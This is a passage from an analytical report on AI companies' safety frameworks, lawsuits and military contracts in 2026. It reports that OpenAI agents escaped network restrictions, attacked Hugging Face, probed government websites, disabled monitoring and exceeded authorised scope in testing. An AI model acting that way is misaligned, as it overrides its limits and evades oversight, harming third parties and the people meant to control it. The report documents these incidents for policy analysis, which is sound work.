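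Williams and Freund weighed those reasons by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when required, and fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to claim that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other safeguards. They preferred the last option, although their first reaction to the new policy had been negative. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused.

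They still identify real losses. Under the old commitment, releasing a dangerous model would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They also think the company could have replaced the commitment with less burdensome unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or a board vote before it released models above a certain level. It is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't meet its remaining unilateral commitments.

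Karnofsky disagrees about the warning. He expects a long period in which Anthropic could no longer show that its models were safe but couldn't convince others that they were dangerous. He thinks that pausing then would make Anthropic look deluded and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit. He also argues that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw. This argument is hard to test, and it suits Anthropic because it implies that the company should stay in front.

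He gives several reasons for not waiting until the old promise came due. Teams needed to know whether to follow the Roadmap or the old requirements, and the distortions were affecting their work every day. Other companies would also have learned from a last-minute change that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Critics can reply that those companies learned the same thing earlier, from the February change.

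The insiders' explanations differ. Anthropic blames a collective action problem, in which each company would be more careful if the others were too. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he doesn't see the race as a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. He attributes the rewrite more to design flaws in the old policy than to the political climate. He considers both explanations honest and says that, from the start, people had understood the policy's purpose differently. If so, a single insider's account can't establish why a company as a whole acted.

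### Revisions after February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and some of the changes strengthened outside oversight. Version 3.2, in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, required the company to disclose when it had removed something from the public version.

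Another change in version 3.4 reduced internal scrutiny. In February, Anthropic had promised to show the full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and to give the others a version with minimal redactions. The company had grown, and it wanted to protect its most sensitive information. But staff who have read the full report are well placed to object if the public version hides too much, and fewer of them will now see it.

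Anthropic also kept changing the thresholds. In May, version 3.3 replaced the test for new chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team that had expert support. Now it must be able to take the place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic says this better reflects the danger it is worried about. The new threshold also sounds harder to meet, since a model could help a team significantly without replacing such an expert.

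Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research twice, settling in July on two ways to cross it. Either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress could double in speed for reasons that plausibly include AI's own contribution. For example, if developers normally triple their computing power each year and also become three times more efficient at using it, they improve ninefold a year. Doubling that speed would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

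Anthropic will not count the threshold as crossed if AI only offsets a slowdown. In a hypothetical case, other obstacles might cut the yearly improvement from ninefold to threefold, which is half the speed because two years of threefold improvement multiply to ninefold. If AI tools then restored the ninefold rate, they would have doubled the speed of progress without meeting the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, not a steady trend. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on the company's own estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic also admits that the threshold has been hard to define. The same threshold determines when its remaining delay commitments apply, so even a technical revision can change what it has promised.

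### OpenAI's framework in 2026

OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework in a year when its own AI agents caused serious incidents, which makes the framework's effect harder to isolate. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the framework's top level, "critical", in cybersecurity. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first at the critical level. A limited release began two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

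These steps follow the framework fairly closely. The 2023 version could have halted development, but the version OpenAI adopted in April 2025 requires safeguards during development as well as before release. A critical rating therefore led to stricter controls and restricted access, and OpenAI could still sell a version of the model. The rating probably also served as a forcing function by getting people to prepare for a danger before anyone had used Astra to cause it.

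The longer pauses look more like responses to incidents. After discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. In September, it paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the September pause to an agent that got around network restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

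The role of OpenAI's safety framework is less clear in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, which cited *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A safety framework is meant to catch such problems before release. But OpenAI had just had two serious incidents involving agents that exceeded their authority, and a US senator had opened an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, so a company without a framework might have made the same decision.

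Karnofsky predicted in February that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. His prediction has mostly been correct so far. The pause in work on Astra in August is a partial exception, but it covered only work that failed to meet the new controls. Anthropic delayed its next model in November, but no commitment required it to. Frameworks seem to have done more to get safeguards built than to stop development.

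### What departing staff say

People who leave a company can be more candid than those who stay, though they are also more likely to be unhappy with it. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on control of highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, which gave him a stake in how the two companies compare but also suggests that he meant his criticism.

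Anthropic has had similar departures. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026, about two weeks before version 3.0. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not accuse the company of violating its policy. In September, another researcher, Jacob Coxon, left, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested, so leaving cost him money. His warning was about the technology more than any gap between Anthropic's policy and its conduct.

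Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Their silence is therefore somewhat more informative, although confidentiality rules still limit what they can reveal. Karnofsky also answers part of the complaint about values by openly defending the practice of balancing safety against business needs. He thinks a company that gave business no weight would fall behind and produce safeguards that nobody else would adopt. An employee who had read the policy as a promise to put safety first could still object to this balancing, which Karnofsky considers a sign that the policy is working properly.

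Leike's complaint about computing power is easier to check than general claims about culture. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem his team was working on, over four years. Internal records of who received the computing power would show whether OpenAI kept that promise.

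## Court and enforcement records: safety statements used against the companies that made them

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records it would not otherwise publish, such as those showing how much computing power OpenAI gave Leike's team. Plaintiffs can also use the company's public statements as evidence. By mid-November 2026, ten US states had sued OpenAI, partly over what it had said about safety. None of these cases had gone to trial, so the states' claims remained allegations.

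### Four legal routes

| Route | Who can sue | What they generally have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection law | State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and, in many states, customers | A claim or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer |
| Charity law | State attorneys general, and donors in limited circumstances | Money or property given for a charitable purpose went to a different one, or the people in charge breached their duty to that purpose |
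| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors who bought or sold shares | The company misled investors about something important. Investors usually also have to prove intent or recklessness, and a loss that resulted |
| Laws that enforce a company's own framework, such as SB 53 | In California, only the attorney general | The company didn't follow the framework it had published |

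Consumer protection law is the easiest of these to use against a safety claim. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) says that under state law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. Florida can seek up to $10,000 per violation if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive, so the state doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to lie.

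The total depends on how a court counts violations. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, 10,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. A court might count far fewer, but a company's lawyers still have more reason to worry about an advertisement than about a safety framework.

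Vague safety statements carry less legal risk than specific ones. Courts often dismiss general boasts as "puffery", which no reasonable person would rely on. A company can use this defence if it said it cares deeply about safety, but probably not if it said it tests every model for a particular danger, because a court can check whether it did.

Securities law will matter more to OpenAI if it sells shares to the public, which it was preparing to do in 2026. Investors who sue over a public offering generally don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them, so a company has a strong reason to list every serious danger in its prospectus. Those warnings protect the company against investors' claims, but state prosecutors can quote them against it in consumer cases.

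### OpenAI's mission and the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit that promised to develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, initially at 100 times their investment. Members of the public couldn't sue OpenAI for ignoring its 2018 Charter, which was a statement of principles, but state attorneys general could enforce the nonprofit's legal purpose because they supervise what charities do with their assets.

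This gave the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, a say in its restructuring. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with both offices. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 removed the caps on investors' profits and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

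Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Both set conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can demand further safeguards or stop a release, and its chair cannot sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

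OpenAI agreed to these terms without a trial, and neither state found that it had broken the law. Still, the terms gave its safety mission more legal force than the Charter ever had. The mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is very vague, but it mattered because OpenAI wanted something that two public officials could obstruct. The terms mostly settle who makes safety decisions and what they may consider, so directors who sincerely believed that a fast release would benefit humanity could approve one without violating them.

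### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He argued that they had "stolen a charity" by turning it into a business. According to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), he wanted more than $130 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, the two executives removed and the restructuring undone.

OpenAI answered that its mission had not changed, that a nonprofit board still ran it, and that Musk's donations came without any commitment to remain a nonprofit. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, partly because it had generated value for the nonprofit. Generating value for the nonprofit is a reasonable test if the mission was to build up a rich charity, but a poor one if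 it was to develop AI in a particular way, because the business could become more reckless while still making the charity richer.

The court dismissed Musk's claims without choosing between these views. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding. California allows three years for claims about a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Because it found the claims were late, the jury didn't consider whether OpenAI's leaders had breached their duty to its original mission. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge suggested this would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact.

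OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a competitor's attempt at sabotage, and Musk did own a rival AI company. But the defence that succeeded could also be used against a donor with no stake in a competitor. A company that departs from its mission in small steps over many years may be hard to sue, because a donor who notices the first step and waits to see what happens can miss the deadline for suing.

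Musk lost, but the trial made hundreds of pages of private messages and notes public. Florida sued two weeks after the verdict, using evidence it would otherwise have had to gather itself. Its complaint quotes from Brockman's diary, where he had considered switching to a for-profit and wrote that "making the money for us sounds great and all". It also cites a former board member's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman.

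### Florida's complaint

On 1 June 2026, Florida sued several OpenAI entities and Altman personally. The safety statements it relies on include a page on OpenAI's website that calls safety "core to our mission", a page about parental controls, and social media posts that, according to the state, assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. Florida also alleges that OpenAI falsely claimed to test ChatGPT adequately.

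In its complaint, Florida asserts "personal knowledge" of what OpenAI said in public but only "information and belief" about everything else. Public statements are useful to a plaintiff because nobody can dispute that the company published them, so Florida only has to show that OpenAI's were misleading. It relies heavily on journalism for this, especially a long April 2026 article in *The New Yorker*, and would need witnesses or documents to prove the same points in court.

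Two of its allegations concern specific safety promises. The first is about OpenAI's pledge to give Leike's team 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023, spread over four years. Florida alleges that the team got only 1–2%, mostly on the oldest and worst chips, but the complaint leaves out the 2023 baseline and the four-year period. If OpenAI's total had, hypothetically, grown tenfold since then, 20% of the 2023 amount would be just 2% of the new total. The complaint doesn't date its estimate, so the two percentages can't be compared directly.

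The second allegation is about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Florida says OpenAI moved the launch to the day before a Google release and did one week of safety testing instead of the months required. It also says that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time, and that employees were dismayed to see the company's new Preparedness Framework treated as an afterthought. Florida uses the framework as evidence that OpenAI's general safety claims were false, which it can do even though no law required OpenAI to follow the framework in 2024.

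Much of the case doesn't depend on OpenAI's statements about safety. Florida also accuses the company of negligence, of failing to warn users, of designing a product that encourages compulsive use, and of collecting children's data without their parents' consent. Under Florida law, an omission can also be deceptive. A 2025 shooting at Florida State University features prominently in the complaint, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for it.

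A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing any model without independent safeguards and approval, and from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, from late October, mentions the request but no ruling.

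The motion relies on OpenAI's warnings as well as its reassurances. Altman had called for the industry to slow down, and Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes the state's reply that OpenAI had asked the government to "tie them to the mast". Florida also cited the company's reports of security incidents. WUSF's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026) reports that the motion also quotes Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, as saying that the company was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

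### Eight more states, then California

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Their attorneys general come from both parties. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports allegations that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. The states say OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by misleading users about these dangers.

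The states suing OpenAI also want to stop it from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). A court that finds a safety claim misleading can order a company to stop making it, but to control what OpenAI builds, the states would need a stronger argument, perhaps based on their claim that OpenAI is a public nuisance.

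Arizona's suit also argues that OpenAI moved away from its original public-interest mission by letting commercial priorities overshadow safety, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* Unlike Musk's claim, Arizona's consumer claim doesn't depend on having donated to OpenAI. Arizona may still have trouble connecting the mission to consumers, since a person who uses ChatGPT to plan meals may never have heard of the mission. OpenAI responded to the suits by pointing to its protections for young users, such as parental controls, and said it would keep improving them.

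California's suit, filed on 16 November, is the closest to the concerns of frontier safety frameworks, as it is about the Hugging Face attack in July and how OpenAI tests its most capable models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure, isolated environments. The state calls these assurances misleading because, it says, OpenAI had missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping and had failed to follow its own internal policies.

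These claims are much more specific than a statement that safety is core to a mission, so puffery is a weaker defence. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face and, according to the complaint, admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Whether OpenAI acted carelessly and whether it misled anyone remain in dispute. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that California was singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI company had identified, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

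Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and says it got little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has dealt with his office constructively.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

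The title page of California's complaint cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53. Before the complaint, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, had alleged in an analysis that OpenAI breached SB 53 at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations. The framework says OpenAI will assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign it one of three risk tiers for each: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each tier calls for particular safeguards. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the documents released with these models mentions the tiers.

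OpenAI told *Fortune* it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulations. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack made most obvious. OpenAI might still argue that it promised to assign tiers but not to publish them, and that it assigned them internally. That argument might not be enough, because SB 53 separately requires a public summary of a new frontier model's risk assessment.

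Only the attorney general could sue OpenAI over this. Bonta's office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly, but it did not announce a finding on these allegations. His November suit could still use them, since California's Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that violate other laws.

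Bonta may have chosen the laws he cited because of the remedies they offer. Under SB 53, the maximum fine would be $3 million even if a court accepted all three alleged breaches. The laws he cited let him ask for much broader changes, and he can use them against statements that never appeared in a framework.

### Does the record teach companies to promise less?

Companies that read these complaints could reasonably conclude they should say less about safety. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and Christensen and colleagues warned of it in their theory of aspirational talk.

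The clearest sign of legal caution is that companies now write separate documents for regulators. Anthropic has its Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI its Frontier Governance Framework, each alongside an older voluntary policy. But this separation gives them only limited protection. The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaching the document written for regulators, which a cautious company would have made the easier one to follow. A state can also cite the voluntary policy in a deception case, as Florida did with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. California is using OpenAI's failure to follow internal policies against the company, so a company gains little by making its rules private if it doesn't follow them.

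Vague wording is weaker evidence of a chilling effect, because the discretionary phrases that Stelling and colleagues criticised were in companies' frameworks before SB 53 took effect or any state had sued OpenAI. Altman's new principles, which left out the Charter's promise to assist a rival, also came out before Florida's complaint, though Musk's suit was about to go to trial. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment soon after SB 53 took effect, but gave other reasons. Fear of litigation may have contributed to either decision, but neither company has said so.

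The suits could also discourage companies from admitting danger, which would be worse than companies making fewer promises. Florida and California both quote Christiano's warning about losing control of AI. If prosecutors use a company's reassurances as proof of deception and its warnings as proof of recklessness, its lawyers won't want it to publish either.

OpenAI has kept publishing safety findings so far. In October, after Florida had quoted its earlier disclosures, it reported that some of its agents had disabled monitoring. In November it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise. California promptly used both in its complaint. If Bonta's account of his subpoenas is right, though, OpenAI was much less forthcoming with investigators than these publications suggest. A company can publish carefully chosen findings while refusing to hand over the raw records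 that would let an opponent draw different conclusions.

Companies could sometimes say less about safety without doing harm. Many of the statements in Florida's complaint are marketing, and parents would be no worse off if OpenAI stopped telling them that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers when it wasn't. A detailed promise about testing is more valuable because outsiders can use it to check on the company. The possible penalties helpfully give companies more reason to cut the marketing than the detailed promises, since a misleading advertisement could cost them far more under Florida's law than a breach of SB 53 would.

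Defenders of the new laws argue that the largest developers can no longer stay silent to avoid lawsuits, because SB 53 requires them to publish a framework. Silence never protected them completely, since they could still face claims like Florida's for negligence and failure to warn.

This argument is stronger against saying nothing than against making vague promises. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told *Fortune* that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules and only requires them to follow those rules. OpenAI faces a complaint about risk tiers because it chose to promise them. If it had promised only to consider the danger of losing control of its models, the Midas Project would have had much less to check. The EU's Code of Practice leaves less room for vague promises because its risk criteria are set in advance.

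OpenAI's next revision of its Frontier Governance Framework should provide some evidence of how companies respond to the pressure. OpenAI could keep the tiers and start publishing them, or remove them, which SB 53 allows if the company gives its reasons.

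## Military contracts, revenue and customers: whether safety principles pay

Florida and California are suing OpenAI for allegedly failing to live up to its safety statements, but a powerful customer can also punish a company for following its safety principles. Google and Anthropic each set limits on what the US military could do with their AI, with very different results. Other customers rarely test a company's principles so directly, so it is harder to tell whether safety attracts them.

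### Google and Project Maven

Google joined Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone footage project, in 2017. About 4,000 employees petitioned the company to stay out of "the business of war". On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud division told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. Google published its AI Principles six days later, recording a concession it had already made to its staff.

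The contract was small, but employees predicted in leaked internal emails that it could grow to $250 million a year, which would still have been less than 0.2% of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some required government certifications, so it might not have won anyway. The Pentagon cancelled that contract in 2021 and in 2022 chose Google as one of four suppliers for its replacement. The principles probably delayed Google's military business more than they reduced it.

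On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list of AI applications it had promised not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

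Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change, and some employees objected on internal message boards, but there was no revolt like the one in 2018. Google had dismissed about 50 workers the year before over protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and those dismissals may have discouraged another revolt.

Five months after Google dropped its pledge, the Pentagon signed agreements with Google and Anthropic worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic still had its own limits in place, so Google's agreement may not have been a reward for dropping the pledge.

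### How Anthropic's dispute began

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes events that the two sides mostly accept. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the $200 million agreement of July 2025 was to run for two years.

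The usage policy for this work allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The bans were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law had not been written for what AI could do. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract.

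Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

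### The government's argument

The Pentagon's basic position is that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. On this view, a supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology creates a danger even if it means no harm.

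The government also argued that Claude might fail at a critical moment. If the model refused a request during fighting, people could die. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence included an agency where Claude had turned down questions from researchers, and a possible operation that Anthropic had described as a breach of its terms. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

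Michael made a broader argument on CNBC in November. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic bars its software from battlefield management and weapons development, although most Pentagon suppliers do such work. However, *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a report from the conservative news site RedState that generally presents the ruling as a government win, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permits.

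Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or change Claude in the middle of an operation. The government dropped this part of its case after Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it could not access a model once the military had installed it. The government still argued that Anthropic could secretly train its values into a future version. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

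The government also treated Claude as too useful to give up. In one meeting, it threatened both to declare Anthropic essential to national security and to declare it a risk. On 4 March, after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed using Mythos, a new Anthropic model that finds security flaws in software. Some of this is compatible with a real concern about reliability, since an army cannot immediately replace an important tool, but a new collaboration is harder to reconcile with that concern.

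The strongest argument for limits beyond "all lawful uses" is that the customer writes some of the rules. The Pentagon sets its policy on autonomous weapons in a directive that it can revise itself. It must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of a change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses therefore also agrees to uses that the Pentagon may permit later.

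OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. These limits sound much like the ones Anthropic wanted, but the difference may lie in the wording. A ban that covers only what existing law already forbids is compatible with "all lawful uses", whereas Anthropic wanted its bans to hold whatever the law allowed. In a leaked memo, Amodei, whose company had just lost the business to OpenAI, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

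### Two laws, two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling | Federal judge in California, 27 August 2026: unlawful | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), 25 September 2026: lawful, by 2–1 |
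| Judges' view of the motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Position in late November | A permanent injunction blocks the designation and related measures | In force, with a request for a rehearing pending |

The Washington case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The Act covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product in a way that disrupts how it works. Anthropic argued that Congress meant sabotage. The majority reasoned that a company that deliberately trains a model to refuse some tasks is manipulating it, however "noble" its intentions. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

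Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could presumably apply the same label to any leading AI company, because they all train their models to refuse some requests.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can tell its contractors to remove Claude from their work on its contracts. They have no duty to do so until a contracting officer directs them in writing (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

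### Punished for the limits, or for publicising them?

The two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, which matters to any company deciding whether to publish its limits. If Rita Lin, the judge in California, is right, Anthropic would have lost its contract anyway for refusing the Pentagon's terms, but it faced the wider ban because it argued in public. If the majority on the Washington court is right, a company that kept its limits private would have been in the same danger.

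The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had good evidence for its view. Officials had praised Claude and raised its clearance during the two years that the two bans had been in place. Nobody in the government had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation, and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

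Other evidence suggests that Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract. He issued it two days before Amodei publicly refused, and under its terms Anthropic could have avoided the penalty by signing. His January order also applied to every AI supplier, including those that had never criticised him.

The Pentagon probably had both motives. The refusal is enough to explain why it wanted a different supplier, and Judge Lin agreed it was free to choose one. But the refusal doesn't explain why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from doing non-military business with Anthropic, which looks like punishment for the public argument.

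Google refused military work just as publicly in 2018, also under President Trump, and suffered nothing comparable to what Anthropic did. But Google let a minor contract expire, while Anthropic's model was already part of classified systems and Anthropic wanted to keep supplying it on its own terms.

### What Anthropic lost and gained

The contract itself was small, with a ceiling of $200 million over two years. That is at most $100 million a year, or about 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. Most of the possible loss came from the wider ban. Anthropic told the court that if all the measures stood, they would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50–100% and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

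That was a forecast by a company that needed to show harm to win its case. Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, within a month of Trump's order, so they never had their full effect. The documented losses are smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the ban meant for them. In an April order quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm".

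The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired military officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. The America First Policy Institute filed the only brief for the government. Many of Anthropic's supporters were worried about what the government could do to any contractor, so their briefs are not endorsements of Anthropic's policy or a source of revenue. The employees' brief matters more commercially, because AI companies compete to hire these people.

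The dispute also drew consumers' attention to Claude, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days of Trump's order. But Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl three weeks earlier, and the app was already climbing. The ranking doesn't show that the dispute was profitable, because free downloads earn nothing unless users later pay.

In the worked model from the theory section, a company loses *c* by keeping its promise and *R* by breaking it. The dispute shows that a government can raise *c* far above the value of the lost contract. Anthropic still kept its limits, perhaps because *R* was high too. It told the court that giving them up would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and some of its staff had joined for that purpose.

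### Do business customers choose the safer supplier?

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers for *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2024). Of those who had switched AI models, 46% cited "security and safety considerations" as a reason, slightly more than cited price (44%) or performance (42%).

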